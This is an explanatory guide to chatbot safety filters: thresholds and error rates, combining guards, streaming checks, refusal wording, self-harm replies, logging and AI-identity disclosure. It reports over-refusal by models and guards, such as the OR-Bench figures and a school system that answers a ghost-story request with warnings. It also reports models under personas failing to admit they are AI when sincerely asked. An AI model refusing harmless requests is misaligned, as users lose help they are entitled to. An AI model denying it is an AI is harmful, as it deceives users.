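| 0.3 | 90 | 1,485 | 6% | 0.11 | 0.88 |
| 0.5 | 80 | 495 | 14% | 0.24 | 0.86 |
| 0.7 | 65 | 149 | 30% | 0.41 | 0.78 |
| 0.9 | 40 | 20 | 67% | 0.50 | 0.57 |

Lowering the threshold from 0.7 to 0.5 catches 15 more harmful messages and flags 346 more harmless ones, or about 23 false alarms for each extra catch. Lowering it further, from 0.5 to 0.3, produces 99 false alarms for each extra catch. An operator who thinks missing a harmful message is as bad as 50 false alarms should stop at 0.5. An operator who runs a chatbot for people in crisis might accept 0.3, especially if a flag only adds a helpline number to the reply.

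F1 is a poor substitute for that judgement. The same classifier scores its highest F1 at 0.3, the loosest of the four settings, on the balanced test, and at 0.9, the strictest, on daily traffic. If a builder picks a threshold by F1, how much a miss counts depends on the mix of messages in the test set.

The messages used to tune thresholds must also include harmless ones. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues' classifiers allowed a separate threshold for each category, but they left every threshold at 0.5. Their development prompts were all harmful, so tuning on them would have lowered the thresholds without any penalty for false alarms.

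Separate thresholds are useful because categories differ in both frequency and seriousness. *How Should AI Safety Benchmarks Benchmark Safety?* (2026) multiplies a language model's failure rate in each category by how often that category comes up in real conversations. The same calculation works for a filter. If a chatbot receives 50 insults a day and the filter catches 90% of them, the filter misses 5. If the chatbot also receives 2 messages about self-harm a day and the filter catches half, the filter misses 1. Most operators would still lower the self-harm threshold first, because missing a message about self-harm is more serious than missing an insult.

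François and colleagues found that developers working with open models want adjustable thresholds. A threshold strict enough to keep false positives low can still leave a lot of harm undetected. Na's LeanGuard caught 44.8% of harmful messages at a 1% false-positive rate. At those rates, it would flag about 45 harmful and 99 harmless messages a day on the hypothetical chatbot, a precision of 31%.

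### Which harmless messages the test contains

The counts of 1,020 and 376 false alarms probably overestimate how often false alarms would occur in everyday chat, because da Cruz Filho and colleagues chose many harmless prompts that look harmful. *Evaluating Deception, Not Just Deepfakes* gives a similar warning about testing on difficult harmless examples, and advises estimating false alarms from the system's own harmless traffic.

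The harmless prompts used to set a filter's threshold can greatly change how many harmful prompts it catches. Llorente-Saguer (2026), in *Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams*, tested several guards at thresholds that flagged 1% of harmless prompts. When the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions, ShieldGemma caught 80–95% of harmful prompts, depending on the collection. When they came from XSTest, whose harmless prompts contain alarming words, it caught only 15–31%. ShieldGemma gave some of the XSTest prompts very high scores, so flagging only 1% of them required a threshold above the scores of most harmful prompts. Llama Guard 3's detection rate fell much less, from 94–99% to 87–93%.

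This weakness doesn't show in AUROC, a common summary score. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen harmful message gets a higher score than a randomly chosen harmless one, and it doesn't depend on any threshold. ShieldGemma's AUROC was only 0.05 below Llama Guard 3's (0.94 versus 0.99), but at a 1% false-positive rate on all the harmless prompts together, ShieldGemma caught 30% of the harmful prompts and Llama Guard 3 caught 93%.

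An operator would do best to collect two sets of harmless messages. A random sample of the chatbot's own messages can be used to estimate the number of false alarms per day, and a smaller set of messages that look alarming but are innocent can show which users will trigger the filter. The second set matters more for users such as a history class studying genocide.

### How many test messages are enough

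The Qwen student's false-positive rate of 3.8% comes from 23 flags in 600 harmless prompts. Another 600 prompts of the same kind would have given a somewhat different number. Da Cruz Filho and colleagues estimated the uncertainty by redrawing the test prompts at random 1,000 times, with repeats allowed, and recalculating the rate each time. The middle 95% of the results ran from 2.3% to 5.3%. A standard formula gives almost the same range:

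f ± 1.96 × √[f(1 − f) ÷ n]

On the hypothetical chatbot, that range means 228 to 525 false alarms a day and a precision of 12% to 24%. It also makes the earlier estimate of h very rough. If the student flags 6% of messages, the harmful share could be anywhere from 1.1% to 5.4%. Halving the width of the range takes four times as many test messages.

The formula breaks down when a test finds no errors at all, because it then gives a range of zero width. If the true error rate is f, the chance of seeing no errors in n messages is (1 − f)^n. Setting that chance to 5% and solving for f gives approximately:

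upper limit ≈ 3 ÷ n

Under the rule of three, a filter that flags none of 100 harmless messages could still have a false-positive rate of up to 3%, or about 300 false alarms a day on the hypothetical chatbot. To show that the rate is below 0.1%, an operator would need to test 3,000 harmless messages without a flag. The rule also applies to misses, so a filter that catches all 20 self-harm messages in a test might still miss about one in seven in use.

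Strict thresholds are especially uncertain because they depend on a handful of messages. *What the Guard Misses, the Robot Executes* (2026) reset the thresholds of several guards using 71 harmless instructions to robots, so that each guard flagged exactly one. Each threshold therefore depended on the one or two highest-scoring instructions. With thresholds loosened to flag 7 of the 71, the guards missed fewer instructions with implied harm, but still missed between 13% and 62% of them. At that setting, one guard flagged 13 of 51 other harmless instructions, or 25% instead of the intended 10%.

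All these ranges assume that future messages will resemble the test messages, and they can be badly wrong when that assumption fails. *Safe Resemblance, Silent Propagation* (2026) set a threshold for a text-similarity filter that produced no false alarms on 192 harmless replies from each of two AI models. By the rule of three, the true rate for each model should have been below about 1.6%. But when the wording of the requests and the format of the source material changed, the filter flagged 15 of 192 harmless replies from one model (7.8%) and 69 of 192 from the other (35.9%). The strict threshold had also cut the filter's correct detections for the first model from 11 of 19 to 1. A chatbot's messages can change just as abruptly, for instance when a new group of users joins or a school term starts, so a threshold needs retesting after such changes.

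### When either filter can block, and when both must agree

Two filters can share the decision in two simple ways. The chatbot can block a message when either filter flags it, or only when both do. If their mistakes are independent, the combined rates are:

| Rule | Recall | False-positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Either filter blocks | 1 − (1 − r₁)(1 − r₂) | 1 − (1 − f₁)(1 − f₂) |
| Both filters must agree | r₁ × r₂ | f₁ × f₂ |

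Under the "either" rule, a harmful message passes only if both filters miss it, so the formula multiplies the two miss rates and subtracts the result from 1. Under the "both" rule, the formula multiplies the rates of flagging. With DistilBERT and the Qwen student on the hypothetical chatbot, this gives:

| | Harmful caught | Harmless flagged | Precision |
|---|---|---|---|
| DistilBERT alone | 77 | 1,020 | 7% |
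| Qwen student alone | 71 | 376 | 16% |
| Either | 93 | 1,357 | 6% |
| Both | 55 | 39 | 58% |

The "both" rule looks very attractive here because it produces a tenth of the student's false alarms. It can also save computation, because the slower filter only needs to check the messages that the faster one flagged, about 1,100 of the 10,000. NVIDIA's video models instead apply the "either" rule to their word list and guard model.

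### Filters that make the same mistakes

The figures in that table are too optimistic because they assume that the filters make errors independently. Independence means that when one filter misses a harmful message, the other is no more likely than usual to miss it, and that when one flags a harmless message, the other is no more likely than usual to flag it. Filters that learned from the same examples will usually break this assumption. DistilBERT and the Qwen student learned from the same prompts with labels from the same teacher, so they tend to repeat the teacher's mistakes. Two filters from different teams may also have learned from the same popular public dataset.

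Harmful advice, which teachers and students both detected poorly, shows how this could matter. Recall in that category was about 14% across all of da Cruz Filho and colleagues' harmful prompts. Two independent filters with that recall would together catch about 26%. If both filters miss the same messages, their combined recall stays at 14%.

If we don't assume that the filters' errors are independent, we can only give a range for each combined rate. For DistilBERT and the student, the "either" rule's recall is between 77.1% and 100%. The "both" rule's false-positive rate is between zero and 3.8%, and at 3.8% the rule would remove none of the student's false alarms.

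Real filters overlap only partly. In *WildChat*, an open classifier named Detoxify flagged 8.12% of user messages and OpenAI's moderation service flagged 6.05%. Both flagged 3.73%, and at least one flagged 10.46%, so the "either" rule would block almost three times as many messages as the "both" rule. If the flags were independent, the overlap would be only about 0.5%. The larger overlap doesn't prove that the filters share mistakes, since two good filters would also agree on messages that really are harmful.

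*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (2026) compares guard models with simpler filters that developers use to clean training data. Two of the guards, MD-Judge and Qwen3Guard, agreed with a kappa of 0.60, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. Llama Guard agreed less with either. The guards' verdicts also correlated with a word blocklist, so adding a guard to a word list may add less than the difference in technology suggests. But the guards flagged between 1.5% and 4.2% of the 257,210 sentences that none of the simpler filters had flagged, most often for intellectual property, privacy or political content. A second filter is more likely to help if it covers something the first one doesn't.

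An operator can measure the overlap by running both filters on the same labelled messages and counting the harmful ones that both miss. If DistilBERT's misses and the student's were independent, both would miss about 7 in every 100 harmful messages. If they both miss 15, the "either" rule catches 85%, not the 93% the formula gives. The operator also needs to run the same check on harmless messages.

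### A school system with two thresholds

A single threshold treats a score of 0.51 like one of 0.99. With two thresholds, the chatbot can block the highest scores, pass the lowest and do something milder with the rest. If the invented classifier blocked above 0.9 and passed everything up to 0.3, it would block 40 harmful and 20 harmless messages a day. The middle band would hold 50 harmful messages and 1,465 harmless ones, so the milder response has to be tolerable for users who sent harmless messages.

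EGS, the school safety system that Fei and colleagues published in November 2026, uses this design. It handles a student's message as follows:

1. The word list blocks any message that contains one of the 350 severe terms, chosen partly by odds ratio. Weaker terms count only after the next step.
2. A classifier splits the message into sentences, scores each one and keeps the highest score.
3. The system blocks the message if that score is above 0.92, and sends it on unchanged if it is 0.04 or lower.
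4. For scores in between, a language model with 0.6 billion parameters assigns the message to one of seven risk categories, such as bullying or dangerous substances, or to a safe fallback. EGS then adds written guidance for that category to the chatbot's prompt, covering what to refuse, which risks to explain and what safer alternatives to offer.
5. A second classifier checks the reply in successive blocks of 512 tokens and stops it if any block is harmful.

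In one example from Fei and colleagues, a student asks for urban horror stories. Without EGS, the model lists a few. With EGS, it outputs a warning that such stories can cause anxiety or disturb sleep, and a suggestion to talk to a trusted adult if the student has been feeling low. The researchers present this as a success, but the response might not satisfy a teenager who only wanted a ghost story.

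Scoring a message by its highest-scoring sentence stops a long harmless passage from hiding one harmful sentence. But it also means that any one sentence over the threshold flags the whole message, so false alarms are more likely in longer messages, as they are in longer conversations. The word list and the output check add more false alarms.

The researchers chose 0.04 and 0.92 by trying 100 evenly spaced values for each threshold and keeping the pair with the highest F1 on validation data. These numbers aren't safe to copy into another project because they depend on the mix of messages in the validation data, and a score of 0.92 from one classifier may mean something quite different from 0.92 from another.

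On seven test collections, EGS had the highest F1 on five:

| Collection | Llama Guard 4 | Qwen3Guard 8B | EGS |
|---|---|---|---|
| ToxicChat | 0.454 | 0.608 | 0.894 |
| XSTest | 0.831 | 0.951 | 0.904 |
| OpenAI Moderation | 0.734 | 0.890 | 0.877 |
| BeaverTails | 0.647 | 0.876 | 0.887 |
| EduGuardBench | 0.732 | 0.878 | 0.912 |
| Safe-Child-LLM | 0.830 | 0.724 | 0.950 |
| EMS (the researchers' own) | 0.651 | 0.736 | 0.852 |

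Fei and colleagues attribute the lower XSTest and OpenAI scores to deliberately stricter standards for children. That is plausible, but it also means EGS probably flags some questions that other people consider harmless. The published F1 scores don't show how many, and EduGuardBench can't either, because its 801 prompts are all harmful.

The size of the lead is uncertain too. In Mistral's tests, the same version of Qwen3Guard scored 0.756 on ToxicChat and 0.747 on the OpenAI collection, compared with 0.608 and 0.890 here. Differences in how the tests treated its "controversial" verdicts could explain part of the gap. On EMS, EGS had an advantage because it was trained on data from the same source as the test.

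When the researchers switched on one part of EGS at a time, the check on the student's message gave the largest improvement on ToxicChat. The output check also helped, and the complete system did best.

The guidance for the middle band is meant to improve the replies, so Fei and colleagues tested those separately, on harmful prompts from EduGuardBench. With only a general safety instruction, the language model refused, explained the risk and offered an alternative 63.1% of the time. With EGS it did so 97.9% of the time, and the share of replies that didn't refuse fell from 34.7% to 2.1%. Under a stricter automated judge, clear refusals rose from 32.7% of replies without EGS to 63.9% with it, and 35.6% of the EGS replies still got the worst possible risk score. Both sets of scores show a large improvement, but they differ on whether the remaining problem affects about 2% of replies or about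 a third. A school would need teachers to read a sample of replies before relying on the more favorable scores.

Fei and colleagues acknowledge that EGS depends on well-chosen thresholds and may perform poorly on new expressions and other languages. A question that involves several risks may not fit any of the seven categories. Because the output check evaluates each 512-token block separately, it can miss harm that only becomes clear over a longer passage or cut off a legitimate lesson on a sensitive subject.

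## What gets checked and what the chatbot says when a message is flagged

EGS checks both the student's message and the chatbot's reply. Each check catches things the other can't, but a project that runs on one laptop may be limited to one of them.

### The message, the reply or both

If a user writes that they want to die and the model answers kindly, the reply contains nothing to flag, so only a check on the user's message is likely to notice the distress. A check on the model's reply catches harm that the question gave no hint of. *HaloGuard 2.0* (Lenin, Sangameswaran and S, 2026) gives the example of a harmless question about pesticide toxicity whose answer drifts, several paragraphs in, towards making a toxic chemical.

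Replies seem harder to judge than messages. Lenin and colleagues' company publishes two 0.8-billion-parameter guard models, one for messages and one for replies. On the three test sets with labels for both, the message guard had F1 scores of 98.7, 87.9 and 95.9, and the reply guard had 96.4, 83.5 and 71.9.

A guard meant to check replies can also base its flags on the question instead. Lenin and colleagues tested an early version of their reply guard on 332 questions, each paired with one safe reply and one that turned harmful partway through. The guard flagged only the harmful reply in 13.9% of the pairs, both replies in 45.8%, and neither in 40.4%. It never flagged the safe reply alone. On the harmful replies, its first flag typically came 40 tokens before the harm began. The training data encouraged this, because only 2.2% of its harmful replies contained any harmless text before the harm.

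The researchers added 106,043 replies to the training data, about half of them harmful, with safe and harmful answers to the same questions. They then averaged the retrained model's weights with the original's. Average F1 over six collections rose from 72.8 to 83.6, and false positives fell by 38%. The finished guard still missed 19.5% of harmful replies and flagged 14.3% of safe ones. These results may overstate its accuracy, since the researchers designed the new training data around errors on the same six collections.

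An operator can run the paired test on any guard by giving it the same question twice, once with a plain refusal and once with a bad answer. If the guard flags both, the question is triggering the flag. If a small chatbot can't run every check on both users' messages and its own replies, it is reasonable to check messages for self-harm and replies for everything else.

### One turn or the whole conversation

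Suppose a user asks, "How long would it take before anyone noticed?" and the chatbot answers, "Probably a few days." The meaning depends on what the user wrote just before:

| Previous message | What the exchange means |
|---|---|
| "I've set the office clock five minutes fast." | A prank |
| "I don't think anyone would miss me if I were gone." | Possible suicidal thoughts, and a terrible answer |

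Even a check that receives the question and reply together can't tell the prank from the emergency without the previous message.

On average, though, context adds little. Xu and colleagues trained one classifier on single messages from hostile conversations with chatbots and another on several turns at a time. The first had an F1 of 78.3 and the second 80.8. Most offensive messages are recognisable on their own, but those that need context can be the most serious.

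The usual compromise is to send the guard the last few turns. This leaves out a remark from forty messages ago, and longer inputs take more time and may exceed the length the guard was built for. Lenin and colleagues trained their guard on inputs of up to 2,048 tokens and left scoring whole conversations to future work. A simple addition is to mark a conversation once the self-harm check flags a message, and use a lower self-harm threshold for the rest of it.

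After one abusive message, a guard that judges the whole conversation may keep flagging it long after the user has apologised. The guard's instructions should therefore tell it to judge only the latest message, using the earlier ones as context.

### Checking before or during display

At 20 tokens a second, a 300-token reply takes 15 seconds to generate. If the chatbot checks the finished reply before showing any of it, the user sees nothing for those 15 seconds plus the time the check takes. If it shows the text as it is generated, the user may read something harmful before the check is done.

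Qwen3Guard-Stream, a version of Qwen's guard, scores every token of the reply as the chatbot produces it. It has separate output layers for the user's message and the reply. Training the reply layer requires labels that show where the harm starts. According to the *Qwen3Guard Technical Report*, the developers had several language models continue each harmful reply from every point. They marked a token as the start of the harm if at least 85% of the continuations were harmful and a larger model judged the text up to that token to be harmful in itself.

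The guard flags a reply only after rating two tokens in a row as harmful, so a single odd score can't stop the reply. People marked the first harmful sentence in 813 replies, and the guard's first flag fell within that sentence about 86% of the time. The guard did worse when the text included the chatbot's written reasoning, detecting harm within the first 128 tokens in about 67% of cases. Its accuracy was around two points below that of the version that judges finished text.

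Reading each token once also saves computation. For a 512-token reply, an ordinary guard that reread the whole reply so far after every 32 new tokens would make 16 checks and read 4,352 tokens in total, 8.5 times the length of the reply.

A sentence is a more natural unit to check than a token. *SentGuard* (Yu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) holds back each sentence until a guard model with 4 billion parameters has passed it. The chatbot writes the next sentence during the check, so the main delay is before the first sentence appears. At 20 tokens a second, the user would wait 1.25 seconds for a 25-token opening sentence, plus the time for one check.

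Over five test collections, SentGuard caught 90.5% of harmful replies within two sentences and wrongly flagged 7.41% of safe ones. On WildGuardTest, it caught 83% within the first sentence, compared with 34% for Qwen3Guard-Stream, at similar false-positive rates (4.5% and 4.0%). SentGuard could be detecting harm this early by classifying the question, as HaloGuard did at first, although a guard that used only the question would probably flag more safe replies.

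Yu and colleagues also ran ordinary guards after every sentence, as a builder might. On their own dataset, which includes written reasoning, the ordinary Qwen3Guard flagged 45% of safe replies at some point before they ended. A guard that rarely flags safe replies once they are finished can still flag many of them partway through.

A guard that works alongside the chatbot has to keep up with it. *Predict, Don't React* (2026) measures this with a ratio:

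ρ = guard's time per decision ÷ chatbot's time per token

If ρ is below 1, the guard finishes checking each token before the next one is due. HaloGuard takes about 22 ms per token on an otherwise idle H100, and a chatbot that writes 20 tokens a second takes 50 ms per token, so ρ is 22/50, or 0.44. On a laptop, where the guard and the chatbot share a processor, ρ could easily exceed 1. If it does, the chatbot can buffer its text, which then appears at roughly the guard's pace after an initial delay. Even a fast guard lets through the tokens between the start of the harmful text and the flag, so Lenin and colleagues advise a short buffer wherever no leak is acceptable.

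Word lists have a related problem when a banned phrase begins in one fragment of the reply and ends in the next. *Withholding the Completing Chunk* (2026) describes a filter that holds back the fragment that would complete a match. For the fixed rules it covers, the filter gives the same results as checking buffered text, but it can't recognise a paraphrase.

### A chatbot that changed the subject

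In 2020, Xu and colleagues tested an early and influential chatbot design in which a classifier checked both the user's message and the chatbot's reply. If it flagged either, the chatbot discarded its reply and used a prepared one. In one version, the prepared reply was a fixed line that began "I'm sorry, I'm not sure what to say". In the other, the chatbot asked whether the user wanted to talk about something else and suggested one of 1,087 safe topics at random. For example, when a user boasted of making fun of old people, the chatbot proposed talking about the musician Gary Numan.

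To train the classifier, the researchers paid people to talk to chatbots and try to provoke offensive replies. The resulting 5,784 dialogues contain 78,874 messages. About 40% are offensive, and the chatbots wrote a third of those. Classifiers trained on older data had an F1 of at most 61.5 on these conversations, so the new examples helped far more than the extra turns of context.

The researchers tested the complete system on 180 more conversations of this kind and had people judge whether its replies were acceptable. Other people compared ordinary conversations and chose the chatbot they would rather talk to at length.

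| Filter | Acceptable replies | Preferred over the unfiltered chatbot | Subject changes in ordinary chat |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.0% | – | – |
| Classifier trained on older data | 87.2% | 45% | 2.6% |
| Sensitive-topic classifier | 73.3% | 37% | 8.0% |
| Classifier trained on the provocations | 94.4% | 47% | 0.3% |
| Provocation and topic classifiers | 96.6% | 51% | 4.8% |

Only the 37% result differs significantly from an even split. The topic classifier kept the chatbot off politics, religion, drugs, medical advice and sex, but used alone it made the chatbot duller. Adding it to the best classifier raised the result from 94.4% to 96.6%, a difference of four conversations, which is too few to show that it helped.

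The unfiltered chatbot had little training in refusing requests, so a filter would probably add less to a current model, which has more. The test also rewarded evasion, since a chatbot that always changed the subject would have had an almost perfect safety score.

### Choosing what to say

When harmful messages are rare, most flags are false alarms, so the people who read the chatbot's response have usually done nothing wrong. For the question "How do burglars get in through windows?", the options look like this:

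| Response | Example |
|---|---|
| Silent blocking | Nothing appears. |
| Fixed refusal | "I can't help with that." |
| Explained refusal | "I can't describe break-ins, because that could help someone commit one." |
| Change of subject | "Shall we talk about something else? How about gardening?" |
| Redirection | "I can't describe break-ins, but I can suggest ways to secure a window." |
| Partial help | "Weak catches and open windows are common problems. Good locks help." |

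Silent blocking is the easiest to program but the most confusing, because the user can't tell it from a crash and will probably send the message again.

In *Let Them Down Easy!* (Zheng, Hu and colleagues, 2025), 480 people in the United States rated full answers, partial help, redirection, and refusals with and without an explanation. Each participant read questions with an assigned motive, either harmless or harmful, and rated a reply written in advance. Unexplained refusals were rated worst, especially on helpfulness, satisfaction and willingness to use the chatbot again. Compared with a full answer, partial help lowered positive ratings less than half as much as an unexplained refusal did. Explained refusals and redirection were rated between partial help and unexplained refusals, and the explanation improved ratings of transparency most.

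The assigned motive barely affected the ratings. Participants preferred a full answer even when playing someone with bad intentions, so developers can't rely on user satisfaction to decide what a chatbot should refuse. The participants were also playing roles in single exchanges, and people with a real need might react more strongly.

In Zheng and colleagues' version of partial help, the reply is deliberately vague and includes no notice that something has been left out, so a user could take it for the fullest answer the chatbot can give. The ratings don't capture this drawback. Adding "I'll keep this general" would be more honest, though it might lose some of the goodwill.

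A filter can't write partial help itself, so it has to pass the message to the language model with instructions, as EGS does with ambiguous questions. The instructions are needed because the nine models Zheng and colleagues examined rarely gave partial help on their own.

That study didn't test changing the subject. Xu and colleagues trained versions of their chatbot to give each of their two prepared replies, a fixed line and a change of subject, without a filter. People preferred the fixed-line version to the original chatbot 40% of the time, a significant loss, and the subject-changing version 46% of the time, which was not a significant difference.

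The best reply to an abusive user may depend on the goal. In older studies that Xu and colleagues review, people enjoyed a chatbot more when it answered abuse apologetically and with some emotion. But another study found that avoiding the subject, combined with a prompt that used the person's name, reduced repeated abuse more than empathy did.

Small changes in wording matter too. *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026) proposes a taxonomy of refusals based on pragmatics, the study of what people convey beyond the literal meaning of their words. "The filter stopped this message, and it may be wrong" avoids the accusation in "You broke the rules" and is more accurate when most flags are false alarms.

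### When a message mentions self-harm

Someone who may be at risk needs a different response. Silence or a bare refusal could feel like rejection, and it would be callous to change the subject to a random topic such as Cheetos, which Xu and colleagues' chatbot offered one user. Their study did not cover replies to self-harm, and Zheng and colleagues' satisfaction ratings can't show whether a reply helps a person in crisis.

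The safest starting point is a short message that the operator writes in advance, as part of the self-harm protocol that some laws now require. It can acknowledge what the user said, give a crisis line and the emergency number, and make clear that no person is reading the chat. People can call or text 988 in the United States, or call Samaritans on 116 123 in the UK and Ireland. The language model shouldn't supply these numbers, because it can make them up. The chatbot usually doesn't know where the user is, so the message should list a line for each country with many users, and the operator should check the numbers regularly. In a group channel, the chatbot should send the message to the user privately.

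False alarms are less of a problem if the chatbot adds the crisis message to its answer instead of replacing the answer. A student who asks why Juliet kills herself can get a normal reply about the play, followed by "If any of this is about you, you can talk to someone now." If a user clearly states an intent to die by suicide, the crisis message should come first.

It is harder to say whether the chatbot should keep talking after it flags a message about self-harm. Ending the conversation may leave the person alone, but a small model may say something harmful. One cautious option is to allow short, supportive replies, check each one strictly, and keep the crisis line on the screen. Because self-harm classifiers miss many messages, a permanent link to a crisis line that doesn't depend on the filter is also worth having on the page.

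### Harmless questions that sound dangerous

A filter that reacts to the word "shoot" may refuse the photography question "How do I shoot a wedding in low light?" Researchers call this over-refusal. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026) describes two tests for it, XSTest and the much larger OR-Bench, which has 80,000 harmless but toxic-looking prompts in ten categories.

XSTest has become easy for the leading models. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models* (2026), six commercial models refused between 0.4% and 2.8% of its safe prompts. The same models refused between 6.2% and 32.8% of the 1,319 prompts in OR-Bench-Hard. Those prompts are unusually difficult, so the rates would be much lower in everyday chat, but they give an idea of the refusals a nurse, a crime writer or a history student might meet.

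A refusal can come from a filter outside the model. On OR-Bench-Hard, Anthropic's Opus 5 itself refused 6.2% of the prompts, and a separate filter run by the provider blocked another 17.4%, about three-quarters of the failures. François and colleagues note that most closed models offered to developers over the internet come with such filters. An operator who adds another filter may therefore be adding to refusals that already happen elsewhere. Running a set of harmless prompts with one layer switched off at a time shows which layer is responsible.

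Users can't always clear a flagged message by explaining themselves. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* tested small models run locally and found that a claim of legal authority made them refuse more often. A "this was a mistake" button would help users more than an invitation to rephrase, if the operator looks at the reports.

### What to log, and for how long

To improve a filter, an operator needs some record of what it did. For most purposes, the record can leave out the message itself:

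- the date, and which filter and version made the decision
- the category, the score and the threshold
- whether the filter checked the message or the reply, and what the chatbot did next
- whether the user reported a mistake

These entries show how often each category triggers a flag and whether a new threshold or word-list entry has caused a jump in flags. But someone has to read the text to tell whether a flag was correct.

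For a project without staff, the risks of keeping all the flagged text outweigh the benefits. The hypothetical chatbot with 575 flags a day would collect 17,250 messages in 30 days, most of them harmless. Many would be about health, sex or despair, so the log would put users' most private messages in one file. A stolen laptop or a careless upload to the project's public code page could expose them all. European Union data protection law gives extra protection to information about health and sex life. Replacing usernames with random codes helps only a little, because people name themselves, their schools and their friends in their messages.

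Looking for harmful messages that the filter missed invades privacy even more. That chatbot passes 9,425 messages a day, of which 20 are harmful, so someone would have to read about 470 private messages to find one harmful one. It is better to use test messages written for the purpose or conversations that volunteers agree to share.

A small project could store text only when a user reports a mistake and agrees to include the message, delete it automatically after 30 days, and keep only daily counts after that. The 30-day limit is a judgement, and the right period is however long the operator takes to review the reports. If the filter sends messages to an outside moderation service, that company's retention rules also apply, and users should know about them.

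The chatbot also shouldn't tell a user in distress that it has alerted a moderator when it has only written a line to a file that nobody will open for days.

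## How disclaimers are built and what the law requires

The disclaimer "I'm an AI, and I can make mistakes" combines an AI disclosure with an accuracy warning, which address different misunderstandings. A user who knows that the chatbot is a machine may still trust its arithmetic. The warning can't replace the disclosure either, because people also make mistakes, and a user who checks every answer may still believe that a volunteer is typing them.

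The disclosure applies to the whole conversation, while an accuracy warning can be written for the risk in a particular kind of answer. A homework helper might add "Check the working before you hand this in" below a solution, and a chatbot that discusses medicines might add "Confirm any dose with a pharmacist". The notice laws described below almost entirely concern the disclosure.

### Four forms of AI disclosure

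A permanent label is a line of text near the message box, such as "You're talking to an AI". Fixed code produces it, so the model can't reword it. But the label is part of the page, so it doesn't appear when someone connects the bot to Discord or another chat app, or when another program fetches replies directly from the chatbot's server. Each new connection therefore needs its own disclosure. An easy way to do this is to put "AI" in the bot's display name, as in "Mara (AI)", since chat apps usually show the sender's name beside a message.

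Fixed code can send a first-message notice at the start of the conversation, before the model writes anything. The notice works in any chat app because it is an ordinary message. If a builder instead instructs the model to introduce itself as an AI, the model may shorten the notice, bury it in a cheerful greeting or leave it out.

Even the fixed version can miss people. Code that sends the notice only when a conversation is empty will skip a user who reopens an old conversation after a month. In a group channel, an opening notice reaches only the people present at the start. The Discord channel of David, the storytelling chatbot, averaged a message every 17 seconds, so a notice posted at launch would have scrolled out of sight within minutes. The program needs a record of who has received the notice so it can send one to each newcomer.

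A periodic reminder repeats the disclosure after a set time. Fixed code has to do this, because a language model has no clock and gets the time only if the program writes it into the prompt. The usual bug is a timer that resets. Suppose a page should show a reminder every three hours, and a user chats from 6 pm to 11 pm but reloads the page at 8:30 pm. The reload restores the conversation but restarts the timer, so the next reminder is due at 11:30 pm and the user chats for five hours without seeing one. If the server stores the time of each user's last notice, the reminder appears at 9 pm, even if the user has switched from a laptop to a phone.

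The fourth form is a truthful answer when the user asks whether the chatbot is human. It is the least dependable of the four because the model normally writes the answer. It is also the only one that addresses a user's doubt when it arises.

### Recognising "Are you human?"

A program can make the truthful answer more reliable by detecting the question and sending a fixed reply. The simplest detector is a regular expression, like the ones in keyword filters:

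`\bare you (a |an )?(human|robot|bot|AI|real person)\b`

Some invented messages show where it fails, assuming that the match ignores capitals:

| Message | Pattern | Should the chatbot disclose? |
|---|---|---|
| Are you a robot? | Matches | Yes |
| Is somebody actually typing this? | No match | Yes |
| Jesteś człowiekiem? (Polish for "Are you human?") | No match | Yes |
| Are you a robot expert? | Matches | Not needed |
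| "Are you human, stranger?" asks the elf. | Matches | Depends on whether the user is still playing |

A classifier trained on examples can do better. *The R-U-A-Robot Dataset* (Gros, Li and Yu, 2021) contains more than 2,500 ways of asking "Are you a robot?" and more than 2,500 chosen near misses, for which simply confirming that the system isn't human would be insufficient or sound odd. Without the near misses, a classifier could learn to react to the word "robot" alone.

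Gros and colleagues also asked the research chatbot Blender and two products, Amazon Alexa and Google Assistant, whether they were human. The systems often failed to confirm that they weren't. All three are now several generations old, so the result is mainly a reason to ask current models the same question.

The threshold for this classifier can be low, because false positives do little harm. Suppose that 20 of the hypothetical chatbot's 10,000 daily messages are identity questions, and that the classifier catches 95% of them with a false-positive rate of 1%. It would send the fixed reply 19 times to people who had asked and about 100 times to people who hadn't. This precision of 16% would be very frustrating in a filter that blocked messages, but here the false positives only add a line of text to about one message in a hundred.

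When a user directly asks whether the chatbot is an AI, a fixed line such as "I'm an AI" should replace the model's reply. If the program instead adds the line below a reply that begins "Of course I'm human, silly", the user gets two contradictory answers. In a story, the program can put the line first, outside the fiction, and then let the character continue. *Disclosure By Design* (2026) tries to strike a similar balance between immersive role-play and the user's ability to find out whether they are talking to an AI. It defines a direct identity question as one that requires no further inference, such as "Are you an AI?"

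Voice chatbots must also recognise speech, and their users have less evidence of whether they are talking to a person. *RealityTest* (2026) cites research in which listeners correctly identified AI-generated speech only 60% of the time. *Disclosure By Design* tested models on 7,000 text cases and 42,000 voice cases, with six synthetic voices reading each question. *RealityTest* instead uses questions that people wrote or spoke themselves in five languages, in situations drawn from a population survey and online discussions. An operator should do something similar on a small scale by asking a few users, in each language the chatbot supports, how they would check whether they were talking to a person.

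### Personas that hide the machine

A persona is a role assigned in the operator's standing instructions, such as "You are Mara, a barista who loves old films". A model that follows the role closely may stay in character even when the user sincerely asks who they are talking to.

*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas* (2025) measured how often models acknowledged being AI when they discussed their knowledge and expertise. Some models that readily disclosed this under neutral instructions did so much less often when given a professional persona, and frequent disclosure in one profession didn't guarantee it in another. Models of similar size also differed substantially. An operator therefore can't rely on a model's size, or its behaviour without a persona, to predict disclosure, and has to repeat the identity questions after every change of persona.

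When the persona was a neurosurgeon, an instruction to describe itself truthfully produced substantially more disclosure than a general instruction to be honest. For Mara, "Always be honest" is therefore probably less effective than "If anyone asks about your life, job or training, explain that you are an AI and have none." The study measured discussions of professional expertise, so a companion character might behave differently. Detecting the question in fixed code is still safer, because the reply then doesn't depend on the persona.

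### The European Union's rule for chatbots

The European Union's AI Act has the broadest disclosure rule here because it isn't limited to companion characters. Article 50(1) requires providers to design any AI system that interacts directly with people so that those people learn they are dealing with AI. The duty has applied since 2 August 2026, including to chatbots that were already online.

The AI Omnibus, an amending law that came into force on 27 July 2026, postponed the Act's rules for high-risk systems to 2 December 2027. Goodwin's *Not Delayed, Not Deferred* (2026) explains that the transparency duties went ahead, with a narrow exception for older generative systems. The exception covered a separate duty under Article 50 to put machine-readable marks on generated content, and it expired on 2 December 2026.

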